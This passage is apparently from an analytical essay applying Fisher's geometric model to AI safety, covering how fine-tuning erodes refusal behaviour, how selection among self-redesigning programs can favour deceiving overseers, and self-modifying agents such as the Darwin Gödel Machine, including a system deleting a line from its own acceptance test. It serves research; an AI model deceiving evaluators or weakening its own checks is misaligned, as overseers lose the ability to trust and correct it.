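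Twenty wins spread over nine mutations are a small sample for testing a theory, and even the unadjusted model was not clearly wrong (P = 0.10). Stopping each run when growth had visibly improved may also have favoured large advantages. The experiment measured how much each mutation helped but not how far it moved the virus through a space of traits, so it bears on Kimura's point about survival but not on the best value of x. The point about mutation rates may also matter for AI, because a search can keep only the changes that a person or program proposes.

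### The need for a filter

At Orr's best step size, 82% of changes do harm, and at Rechenberg's, 73% do. Larger steps help only because something discards the harmful changes. Natural selection removes most harmful mutations, and Orr assumes in his derivation that it removes all of them. Rechenberg tested each design and threw away the bad ones. Without such a filter, random steps of any size make the system worse on average, so the best step size is zero.

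Fisher's comparison of ground lost with ground gained shows how good the filter has to be. With 100 traits at distance 1, steps of 0.2 lose 13 units of ground for every unit they gain. If the filter keeps every improvement but also lets through one harmful change in 13, the losses cancel the gains. For steps of 0.4 the limit is one in 236, whereas for steps of 0.02 the filter could pass three quarters of the harmful changes and the system would still improve. A poor filter therefore calls for smaller steps. If it misses 10% of harmful changes, the best x falls from 0.61 to about 0.4, and the top speed falls by a third. (This assumes that the filter misses large and small harms equally often. A real test would probably catch large ones more easily, which would make large steps somewhat safer than these figures suggest.)

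A filter also has to test for the right things. Zhang and Li, for example, tested their model's edits only on mathematics, so their test could easily accept an edit that made the model less honest.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much damage the filter could miss. Suppose that in the earlier system, with 5 perfect safety traits out of 100, the filter tests only the other 95. At Rechenberg's best step size, by the time the tested traits' distance to the optimum has halved from 1 to 0.5, the squared distance of the safety traits has risen from zero to about 0.04. With standardised steps of 0.1, the same progress takes about three times as many trials, but the squared distance rises only to about 0.005. So for a property that nobody tests, smaller steps are safer even when the filter works perfectly on everything else.

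The filter must also remove harmful changes before they do damage. A harmful mutation in a virus does not harm the researcher's work, because the affected viruses leave fewer descendants. An AI system that modifies itself while in use could do damage before anyone has tested the new version, and restoring the old one would not undo the damage.

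## The case that direction matters more than size

Fisher's odds assume a random direction, but a training step is chosen to lower the *training loss*, the model's error on its training data. If the loss is perfectly round, like Fisher's sphere, a gradient step points straight at the optimum. That step, starting at distance z from the optimum, lowers the loss at any length up to 2z, however many weights the model has. Fisher's standard magnitude for a random jump is 2z/√n, where n is the number of weights. In a model with a billion weights, a gradient step could be about 32,000 times that long before it raised the training loss.

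### How far a gradient step can go

Real losses are not round, but a similar guarantee holds for them. Let g be the gradient and η the *learning rate*, the number that training multiplies the gradient by to get the step. The step is then −ηg, and its length is η|g|. The *curvature* of the loss in a given direction is how fast its slope changes along that direction. If the curvature never exceeds L, the step changes the loss by at most

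−η|g|² + ½Lη²|g|² = −η|g|²(1 − ηL/2).

The first term is what the change would be if the slope stayed the same for the whole step, and the second is the most that curvature can offset it. The total is negative whenever η is below 2/L. The number of weights does not appear in this limit.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is 5w², which has a curvature L of 10. The gradient is 10w. A learning rate of 0.1 takes w straight to zero, where the loss is lowest. A learning rate of 0.2, which is 2/L, takes w to −w, where the loss is the same as before. At 0.25 the weight goes to −1.5w, and it gets further from zero with every step. In a model with many weights, each direction has its own curvature, and the direction with the highest curvature limits how large the learning rate can be.

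*Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) calls this guarantee the descent lemma and notes that researchers generally assumed it applied in practice, because engineers choose learning rates by trial and error. Experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) contradicted that assumption. During training, the curvature in the sharpest direction typically rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there. The loss rose on some steps but fell over longer periods.

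In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models with up to 787 million weights. They examined more than 3,000 saved versions from over 100 training runs and often found the learning rate close to its limit. The pattern disappeared when the learning rate was small enough or when each step used few training examples. Models trained with a peak learning rate about ten times the estimated limit ended up worse.

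A lower learning rate may therefore add less of a safety margin than expected, because the curvature can rise in response. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, saw such a rise in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, as its learning rate fell. But Cai and colleagues found that after a large enough cut in the learning rate, the curvature did not rise enough during the run to cancel the added margin.

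### A property that nobody is training

The guarantee covers only the training loss. Consider a second loss that training ignores, such as one that is high when the model is unlikely to refuse harmful requests. An update of length r changes this second loss by approximately

r|h| cos φ + ½κr².

Here h is the gradient of the second loss, φ is the angle between the update and the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and κ is the loss's curvature along the update. The first-order term measures how much the update overlaps with the harmful direction. If it is negative, training improves the property by accident. The second-order term comes from the curvature and grows with the square of the step size.

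Suppose |h| is 1, cos φ is 0.1 and κ is 2. A step of 0.01 then causes harm of 0.001 through overlap and 0.0001 through curvature. A step of 0.1 causes 0.01 through each, and a step of 1 causes 0.1 through overlap and 1 through curvature. Most of the harm therefore comes from overlap in steps shorter than 0.1 and from curvature in longer ones.

Fisher's rule that average harm grows with r² comes from the second term alone, because the first term averages zero over random jumps and is zero at the optimum. Training need not be random or start at the optimum, so it can push towards harm step after step. If overlap with the harmful direction is the main problem, halving the step only halves the harm and also halves the progress.

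*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, the gradients for the user's task and for safety conflict, so a short step along either one worsens the other objective. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions would conflict half the time. The size of the overlap between the gradients and whether it keeps the same sign from step to step matter more.

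Kalra and colleagues measured how far a step that lowers one loss can go before it raises another. According to the formula, if the overlap is helpful, the step also lowers the second loss as long as it is shorter than r = 2|h||cos φ|/κ. Beyond that length, curvature makes the step raise the second loss. If the overlap is harmful, even a very short step raises it.

Kalra and colleagues computed steps for OLMo-2 from various mixtures of mathematics and ordinary web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, a step raised the loss on web text at about a tenth of the size at which it raised the loss on their other tests. Adding web text to the mixture changed the direction of the step and so allowed a longer one. A mixture with about 70% web text allowed the longest step that did not raise the loss on any test. In training runs, about 60% web text gave the best balance between mathematics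 and general knowledge. They did not test safety behaviour, but their results show that the right limit on step size can depend on direction.

### Why a random update should be harmless

Springer and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, begin with a reassuring calculation. It uses the *Fisher information matrix*, F, named after the same Fisher, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities react to a small change of weights in each direction. The matrix has n perpendicular directions, each with a sensitivity called an eigenvalue, and Tr(F) is the sum of these eigenvalues. For a random update of length r (η in their notation), the expected loss of safety is

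r²Tr(F)/(2n),

which is half the squared step times the average sensitivity. The result has the same form as the one for Haldane's ellipse, but in a language model nearly all the sensitivities may be close to zero.

Suppose a model has a billion weights and only 100 directions affect safety, each with a sensitivity of 1,000. A random update of length r reduces safety by 0.00005r² on average. An update of the same length entirely within those 100 directions reduces it by 500r², ten million times as much.

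The comparison holds the total length r fixed. If every weight instead moves by a typical amount σ, then r = σ√n and the expected loss becomes σ²Tr(F)/2. The number of weights n cancels out, so a huge model is not automatically safe from random changes.

Springer and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's weights in random directions. They cite earlier work in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. They also cite experiments in which fewer than 100 steps of training on harmless instructions sharply reduced refusals.

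### How a path can bend towards harm

The gradient changes during fine-tuning, so training that starts in a safe direction can later become harmful. A made-up model with two weights, u and v, shows how. Its training loss is −u − cuv, where c is a positive constant, and its safety loss is ½v². Both weights start at zero, where the gradient has no component along v, so a check of the first step would find nothing wrong. But once u has grown, raising v also lowers the training loss, so training starts to increase v. After a short time t, u is about t, v is about ½ct², and the safety loss is about c²t⁴/8, so doubling a short training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

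Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning behaves like this under three conditions:

- Safety depends strongly on a small number of directions and hardly at all on the rest.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The curvature of the training loss turns the path towards them, as the term cuv does in the example.

They call the strength of this turning γ and conclude that early in training the safety loss grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. If so, removing the sensitive directions from the update once, at the start, gives only temporary protection.

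If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the loss of safety grows as t². When t is small, this is larger than the t⁴ loss caused by a path that bends into those directions. But the t⁴ loss is easier to miss, because a short trial run would show almost none of it.

The argument assumes that the initial model's output probabilities already match the ideal for every safety skill. The loss of safety is then the KL divergence between the old and new models on safety prompts. An appendix weakens this assumption, but the weaker version still requires that no small change of weights would improve the skill. Real models usually have room for improvement, so some updates could make them safer.

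The proof also has a gap, because it subtracts an error term of order t³ from a loss of order t⁴, and the error term is larger when t is small. This matters because the safe region may bend as well. If the safety loss in the two-weight example were ½(v − ½cu²)², all three conditions would still hold, but the path would follow the minimum of the safety loss and almost no safety would be lost. Another appendix lets the sensitive directions turn during training but requires the path to bend towards them strongly enough to outweigh this. The fourth-power law is therefore a plausible mechanism that has not been established for language models.

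### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested whether a few directions dominate and whether overlap with those directions predicts harm. They did not measure γ or check whether harm grows as t⁴.

For the first test, they estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 examples has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared 100 safety examples with 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27% for science, so safety does seem to be unusually concentrated.

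For the second test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets. Another AI model then rated their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table gives the average scores when training could change all the weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
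| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmless instructions chosen to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The damage depends on both the kind of data and the model. A hundred school maths problems did nearly as much damage to Qwen3 as the openly harmful answers, but they did little damage to Llama.

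Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score from F and each update to predict the damage. The score generally separated the dangerous data sets from the benign ones, but it failed to do so for the 100 instructions chosen to break safety. It also didn't clearly track harm under LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The score grows with the square of the update's length, so a longer update gets a higher score even if it is no more closely aligned with the sensitive directions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

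Guo and colleagues also tested overlap by comparing three sets of harmless training examples: some whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, some whose gradients conflicted little, and some chosen at random. All three sets broke safety to a comparable degree. If examples with little overlap do similar damage, overlap at the start can't be the whole explanation. Across their experiments, as few as 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%.

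They also found that F changes during fine-tuning. In one part of the model's last layer, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the largest safety eigenvalue 11.2-fold, compared with about 1.2-fold for science questions. A map of the sensitive directions made before fine-tuning can therefore quickly become outdated.

### Wide one way and narrow another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured the effect of direction more directly. They subtracted an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned version and called the difference the *alignment direction*. They then moved the aligned model's weights along this direction, and along one obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data, to see how far the weights could move in each before safety failed.

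| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin". In these models, switching from one direction to the other had as much effect as making the step 13 to 67 times as long. Even the wide direction has a limit, since moving all the way back along it restores the unaligned model.

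They used this finding to design a training method, also called AsFT, that penalises any part of an update perpendicular to the alignment direction. In one set of experiments, where between 0% and 20% of the training data was harmful, models gave unsafe answers to an average of 21.5% of malicious instructions after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% after AsFT. Accuracy on the intended task stayed at about 83% to 84%.

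When Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, harmfulness stayed high. They take this as evidence that the choice of direction matters, but AsFT may work partly by simply limiting the size of updates. A single direction is a tiny part of weight space, so almost all of a typical update is perpendicular to it. Penalising the perpendicular part would therefore shorten nearly the whole update, while penalising the part along the alignment direction would change very little. A fair test would compare AsFT with a method that shortens every update by the same amount without changing its direction.

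### Whether safety has directions of its own

If safety depended on a few directions that nothing else used, developers could freeze those and train the rest freely. Some evidence supports that premise. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from different safety examples lie mostly in a small subspace, and that one refusal example gives nearly the same gradient direction as a whole batch.

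Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, go further and argue that safety has its own region of the loss landscape, which fine-tuning barely disturbs. They compared six models' losses on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.995 for harmful prompts but no higher than 0.51 for general ones. They also mapped how one Llama model's loss changed as they shifted its weights. By their measure, fine-tuning changed the map's shape by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general content. But each map covered only two directions and 32 examples. A model can also keep the same pattern of losses across harmful prompts and still refuse fewer of them.

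Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on five models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* and found no separate safety subspace. They took the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights and projected two kinds of later update onto them, one from training on maths problems and one from training on harmful answers. Both kinds had about the same share of their squared length in these directions. Projecting onto these directions rather than random ones made the models better at maths after the maths updates and more harmful after the harmful updates.

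They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data and tried to remove only the harm. For the largest model, a 7-billion-weight Qwen, fine-tuning had raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Removing the part of the update that lay in the top half of the alignment directions left accuracy at 75% and harmfulness at 1.60. Removing a random half of the same size left accuracy at 75% too, with slightly lower harmfulness (1.48). Targeting the supposed safety directions therefore gave no advantage.

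Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether four existing methods for locating safety-critical weights find the same ones when given ten different sets of harmful questions. They could not reproduce the results of one method, which looks for whole layers. For the other three, usually 28% to 72% of the components found with at least one set were found with all ten. This share fell when they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary tasks, from 62% to 16% for one method on Llama-2.

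An overlap of 0.28 is low if the goal is to identify exactly which weights to freeze, but it is far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically no weights in common. Li and colleagues give good reason to distrust the existing maps, but their results don't show that safety is spread evenly through a model.

Much of this dispute comes from treating the claim that safety depends on few directions as if it meant that those directions are separate from the ones ordinary skills depend on. Safety could depend on a small number of directions that ordinary skills also depend on, which would fit both the concentrated eigenvalues and the results of Ponkshe and colleagues. The bending argument requires only that the sensitive directions be few. A developer can freeze them without slowing useful learning only if they are also separate, and the evidence for that is much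 weaker.

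## The case that rewritten code and redesigned successors do not fit the model

A gradient step changes the values of a model's weights but not the number of weights or how they are arranged, so we can always measure how far the model has moved. A designer who builds a replacement can change the number and arrangement too. If a model with 9 billion weights designs a successor with 27 billion, we cannot subtract one set of weights from the other, so there is no step size r to put into Fisher's formula. On this view, Fisher's argument cannot be stated for a redesigned successor.

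### A tree without distances

Harris turns this view into mathematics, starting from a biological model in which step size matters a great deal. Offspring differ from their parents by a random amount of typical size σ in each of d traits, and fitness forms a bell-shaped peak of width s. When σ is small, the population's growth rate settles at about e^(−dσ/(2s)) of the highest possible rate. With 100 traits, growth is 61% of the maximum when σ is a hundredth of s, and less than 1% when σ is a tenth of s. A population can therefore grow faster on a low, broad peak than on a high, narrow one.

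Harris then drops the peak, the traits and σ. A terabyte of memory can hold any of about 10^(2.4 trillion) different programs, nearly all of which crash or run forever. In the new model, each working program has branches leading to the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability but no length. These probabilities depend on the program's code and are outside human control, but humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, which Harris defines as the program's fitness.

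Fitness need not rise in a tree of programs that design their successors. If each program designs exactly one successor, half as fit as itself, fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there are no alternatives to select. Harris shows that long-run success depends on a program's "lineage exponent", the average rate at which all its descendants together multiply, so a program of mediocre fitness that designs excellent successors can outlast a much fitter one that doesn't.

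Fitness does rise under a condition that Harris calls *η-locking*. Every program must have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, which is equally fit and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program can approach.

Suppose that limit is 2 and η is 10%. A locked program with fitness 2 doubles its numbers every generation. The unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locking, so they can multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. After 50 generations, their numbers relative to the best locked line have fallen by a factor of nearly 200. Locked lines with lower fitness also fall behind the best locked line.

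A locked copy is a step of length zero, and Harris proves that such copies eventually make up almost the whole population. The model has no distances between different designs, but its guarantee of progress still comes from designs that do not change. The guarantee also concerns average fitness, and a high average would not make the population safe if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

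### Selection for deception

Harris also uses the tree to study AI systems that deceive the people who allocate computing power. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deception, and successors inherit the two independently. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, because the sum can reach its maximum only if both parts do.

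This can happen even if deception adds little fitness. If capability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception only 0.1, the fittest programs are still the ones that deceive as much as possible. The result depends more on Harris's assumption that a deceptive program is just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. If deception used up effort that could have gone into capability, the fittest reachable program might be honest.

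The proof does not depend on how much a successor differs from its parent. A limit on step size would therefore not prevent this outcome unless it made the deceptive designs unreachable. Harris instead suggests allocating computing power according to objective automated tests rather than human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators.

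### Designers with foresight

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich draw a similar contrast between biology and AI. They are replying to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. They hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In their account, biological evolution typically proceeds by small variations and recombinations, whereas AI systems may change through wholesale replacement and large leaps, whether the designer is a human or another AI.

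They add that AI developers borrow freely from one another. A system that combines parts of several earlier ones has no single parent from which to measure a step. (Harris's tree leaves this out, along with any partial reuse of old code.)

Boudry and Friederich attribute the leaps to foresight, since engineers can predict, though far from perfectly, what a change will do. Their explanation is about the direction of a step. As with training, foresight makes a long step less random only for the outcomes the designer tries to predict.

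If redesign has no step size, it also lacks the protection that small steps give. In Fisher's model, a small step leaves every trait close to where it was, even traits that nobody is paying attention to. A successor written from scratch keeps nothing by default. For it to refuse harmful requests as its parent did, its designer has to know that the parts responsible matter, and then copy or rebuild them.

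Boudry and Friederich are less worried than Hendrycks because they think people can breed AI systems for docility, as farmers did with animals. But they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. In a later post, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry emphasizes selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

### What random edits do to a program

Today's self-modifying systems mostly edit existing code. Code still looks like a poor fit for Fisher's model, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. If software were that fragile everywhere, the size of an edit would hardly matter.

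Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested how random edits affected 22 programs with more than 150,000 lines of code in total. They copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code at random, editing only code that the program's tests ran, and made at least 200 variants of every program for each kind of edit. On average, 36.8% of the variants still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

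Weak tests explain only part of this. Four small sorting programs had tests that ran every line, yet the programs still passed those tests after 26.7% of edits. Schulte and colleagues checked 35 of the passing variants of one program by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly. Some differed from the original only in the spaces they printed, and others did redundant work or changed a value that the program never used again.

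When Schulte and colleagues tested variants of that program only for whether they compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% passed. Only about a quarter passed the full tests, so more than half of all edits, and most of the harmful ones, must have produced a program that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (Harrand, Allier and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on six widely used Java programs. Of 180,207 variants, 98,225 compiled, and 23,445 of those passed every test. The paper reports a success rate of 23.9%, which excludes variants that didn't compile. Schulte and colleagues counted those as failures, and by their method the Java rate is 13%. The number of tests covering a piece of code made almost no difference to how often it tolerated an edit. One edit removed the entire body of a method that 624 tests ran about 6,000 times, and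 every test still passed.

The knob on Fisher's microscope can turn by any amount, however small, and a small enough random turn helps almost half the time. Most of the smallest code edits in these experiments break the program, and nearly all the rest have no visible effect. Fisher's limit for tiny steps therefore has no counterpart in random edits to code.

### The number of edits as a step size

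The *number* of edits does behave somewhat like a step size. *Evolving Software* (2023) cites an experiment in which a program survived one random edit 16% of the time and four at once 0.06% of the time. This is close to the rate expected if each edit did its damage independently, which is 0.16⁴, or about 0.07%.

A program can often survive many edits at once if each one is first screened for harm. *Evolving Software* reports the results of making every possible edit of three simple types to the tested parts of a program that converts units of measurement. Of the 41,344 edits, 14,726 were harmless on their own. When the experimenters applied 190 of these together, half of the resulting programs still passed the original tests. The rest failed because edits that were harmless separately did damage in combination, an effect biologists call *epistasis*.

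The program also had a bug, and the experiment measured how often a random set of screened edits happened to fix it. More edits meant more chances of including a fix but also more chances of breaking something else. The formula that fitted the results was

chance of a fix ≈ a·n·e^(−bn) + c,

where n is the number of edits and a, b and c are constants. Leaving aside the small constant c, the chance rises at first, peaks at n = 1/b and then falls. If half the programs survive 190 edits, 1/b is about 274, and the observed peak was at 271. At the peak, 2.2% of variants fixed the bug, compared with 0.022% for single edits.

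This is the same trade-off that makes medium-sized mutations the most productive in Kimura's version of Fisher's model. But across ten bugs from Java programs, the best number of edits ranged from 1 to 91, and for four of the bugs it was 1. *Evolving Software* found no easily measured property of a program, such as its length, that predicted the best number. A general limit, such as 20 edits at a time, would be far too cautious for one program and far too risky for another.

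A smaller edit does not always have a more limited effect. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) describes faults planted in OpenStack, a system that runs cloud data centres. Small faults made by fixed rules more often let the software keep running, so errors could spread from one component to another. Broader faults written by a language model more often stayed within one component or disrupted the whole system. The two sets of faults also differed in how they were made, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the mechanism is plausible because a fault can spread unnoticed only if the software keeps running.

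### Edits written by a language model

An AI that edits its own code does not choose edits at random. One definition of recursive self-design, in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), explicitly requires more than random changes. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2023) compared random edits to JCodec, a Java project, with rewrites by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. The table counts each distinct edit once and leaves out edits that changed nothing.

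| Source of the edit | Distinct edits | Passed every test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random copying, deleting, replacing or swapping | 896 | 80 | 9% |
| Random insertion of a command to stop, skip or return | 785 | 161 | 21% |
| Language model, with basic instructions | 324 | 154 | 48% |
| Language model, with an example of a good edit | 332 | 110 | 33% |

With basic instructions, the model's edits were more than twice as likely to pass the tests as the better kind of random edit. But the model's edits were also more repetitive, and in a later search a random edit produced the largest gain in speed (508 milliseconds, against 395 for the model's best). An edit can also pass the tests without being useful. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) notes that edits by language models often have no observable effect.

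Brownlee and colleagues examined why including an example of a good edit in the instructions made the model less reliable. In one series of edits, the model worked towards replacing a function call with the function's own code under both versions of the instructions. With the example, it attempted this almost at once and probably produced invalid code, whereas with the basic instructions it got there through a series of smaller changes. This single case is weak evidence that a designer with some understanding of the code can still benefit from short steps.

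### Agents that rewrite themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The system begins with one coding agent, whose Python code lets it run commands and edit files. The weights of its language model never change. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model analyses the agent's test results and proposes a new feature, which the agent then adds to its own code. Each new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140. Any agent that runs and can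 still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, up from 20%. On another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were modest. For instance, the agent learned to replace a particular string in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

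A version of the system that kept only its latest working agent, instead of an archive, made less progress. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench got worse twice, in rounds 4 and 56, before improving again, though some of this may be noise in the scores. Fisher's model has one optimum, so reaching a better design never requires passing through a worse one. Like Harris's locked copies, the archive keeps earlier versions available unchanged when a later one turns out badly.

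The same edits had very different effects with different language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the edited code scored 59.5% and the unedited code 19.0%. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The gain was about four times as large with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with o3-mini, so the size of a code edit can't determine the size of its effect.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents. But they selected agents for coding ability, and they warn that such a process could amplify misalignment over generations if its tests don't cover properties such as safety.

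Later systems extend the idea. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the performance of its descendants, much as Harris's lineage exponent does, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its own archive or its rule for choosing parents, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

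### Measuring a step by its effects

Two systems with no code in common can still answer the same questions. Suppose a parent refuses 495 of 500 harmful requests and its successor refuses 480. The refusal rate has fallen by three percentage points, whether the successor is a light edit of the parent or an entirely new design. KL divergence can sometimes give a more detailed comparison, but only if both systems assign probabilities to the same set of possible outputs.

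He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs is already a measurement of this kind. A typical edit changed the outcome on roughly 22% of tasks, though some of those changes were due to chance. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" for systems that improve themselves over many rounds, which combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution. Including wording is questionable, since a successor could refuse the same requests in different words. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measures safety directly, before and after models train on data they generated themselves, and reports a decline in every model tested.

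This reply preserves the idea of step size but risks circularity. If step size means the amount of safety lost, then large steps damage safety by definition. To test Fisher's argument, researchers have to measure the step on one set of behaviours, such as ordinary tasks, and the damage on another.

Tests also miss changes in behaviour. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed all the original tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant had fixed a planted bug. The original tests showed no difference in these variants, even though they behaved differently in situations the tests didn't cover. Those changes were improvements, but an untested change in an AI system could just as well make it less honest. Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. If a successor does something disastrous once in 10,000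 tasks, a test of 500 tasks will miss it 95% of the time.

Edits to the process of self-modification are harder still to measure. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes updates that alter a system's later behaviour from changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. A system could delete one line from its own acceptance test and still answer every question exactly as before. Measured by change in behaviour, the size of that step would be zero. The damage would appear only in later rounds, when the weakened test let a harmful edit through.

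## How many independent properties one change disturbs

Fisher's standard magnitude, the step size at which only 16% of random changes help, is 2z/√n, where z is the distance to the optimum and n is the number of independent traits. This is 63% of the distance to the optimum for a system with ten traits, and 0.006% for a system with a billion. A language model has billions of weights but probably far fewer behaviours that can vary independently, so whether Fisher's argument rules out nearly every random change or only very large ones depends on which of these n counts. Although n affects the chance that a random step helps, it does not affect the average damage, which is r² for a step of size r.

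### The cost of complexity

Orr argued in 2000 that complex organisms adapt more slowly than simple ones, and named this the "cost of complexity". Tenaillon calls it a triple cost because, in organisms with more traits, fewer mutations are beneficial, each beneficial mutation helps less, and the smaller benefit makes it more likely to be lost by chance. Razib's *The adaptive space of complexity* quotes Orr's conclusion that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits.

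The formulas already given show how much additional traits slow adaptation. For mutations of size 0.2 in an organism at distance 1 from its optimum, going from 25 traits to 100 roughly halves the share of mutations that help, from 31% to 16%, but makes adaptation about 11 times slower. Going from 100 traits to 400 makes it another 52 times slower. An engineer who keeps every improvement loses none by chance, so going from 25 traits to 100 slows the engineer's progress only about fivefold.

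### Changes that touch only some traits

Orr's result assumes that every mutation affects every trait, but real mutations may affect only a few. In an example from Zhang (2023), mutations that cause cystic fibrosis also make men infertile, but nobody expects them to alter every other trait. Traits may also come in *modules*, groups that mutations alter together without affecting the rest of the organism. This might seem to mean that n should be the size of a module.

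Tenaillon, citing work by Welch and Waxman, reports that some cost of complexity always seems to remain. Suppose 100 traits form ten modules of ten, and each mutation of size 0.2 alters only one module. If all ten modules are equally badly adapted, each is only 0.32 (1/√10) from its own optimum, so a mutation overshoots more easily. This exactly cancels the benefit of having fewer traits to get right, and adaptation is no faster than if each mutation altered all 100 traits. If all the organism's faults lie in one module, only about 4% of mutations help, but their benefits are so much larger that adaptation is about four times as fast. An organism with only ten traits would still adapt ten times faster than that.

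Modules change how damage is distributed. In the earlier system, 5 of 100 traits concerned safety, and every random change did them a little harm. If those five formed a module that only one change in twenty altered, the average harm would be the same, but all of it would come from that one change. Someone who tested only a few changes could easily miss the harmful one and conclude that safety was not at risk.

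### The mouse skeletons

A third objection is that mutations affecting more traits may also have larger effects on each. Kenney-Hunt, Wang and colleagues crossed two inbred strains of mice and measured 70 skeletal traits in 1,040 animals (*Pleiotropic Patterns of Quantitative Trait Loci for 70 Murine Skeletal Traits*). They found 798 links between a stretch of the genome and a single trait. Many of these stretches coincided, leaving 105 regions that affected an average of seven or eight traits each, about a tenth of those measured.

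*Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the 'cost of complexity'* (Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues, 2008) reports evidence from the same mice that a region affecting more traits also has a larger effect on each one. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) found a similar pattern in mutant yeast, worms and mice. Most genes altered few traits, but those that altered more had larger effects per trait. They calculated that, given this pattern, organisms of intermediate complexity would adapt fastest. Razib quotes their conclusion that pleiotropy has promoted the evolution of complexity.

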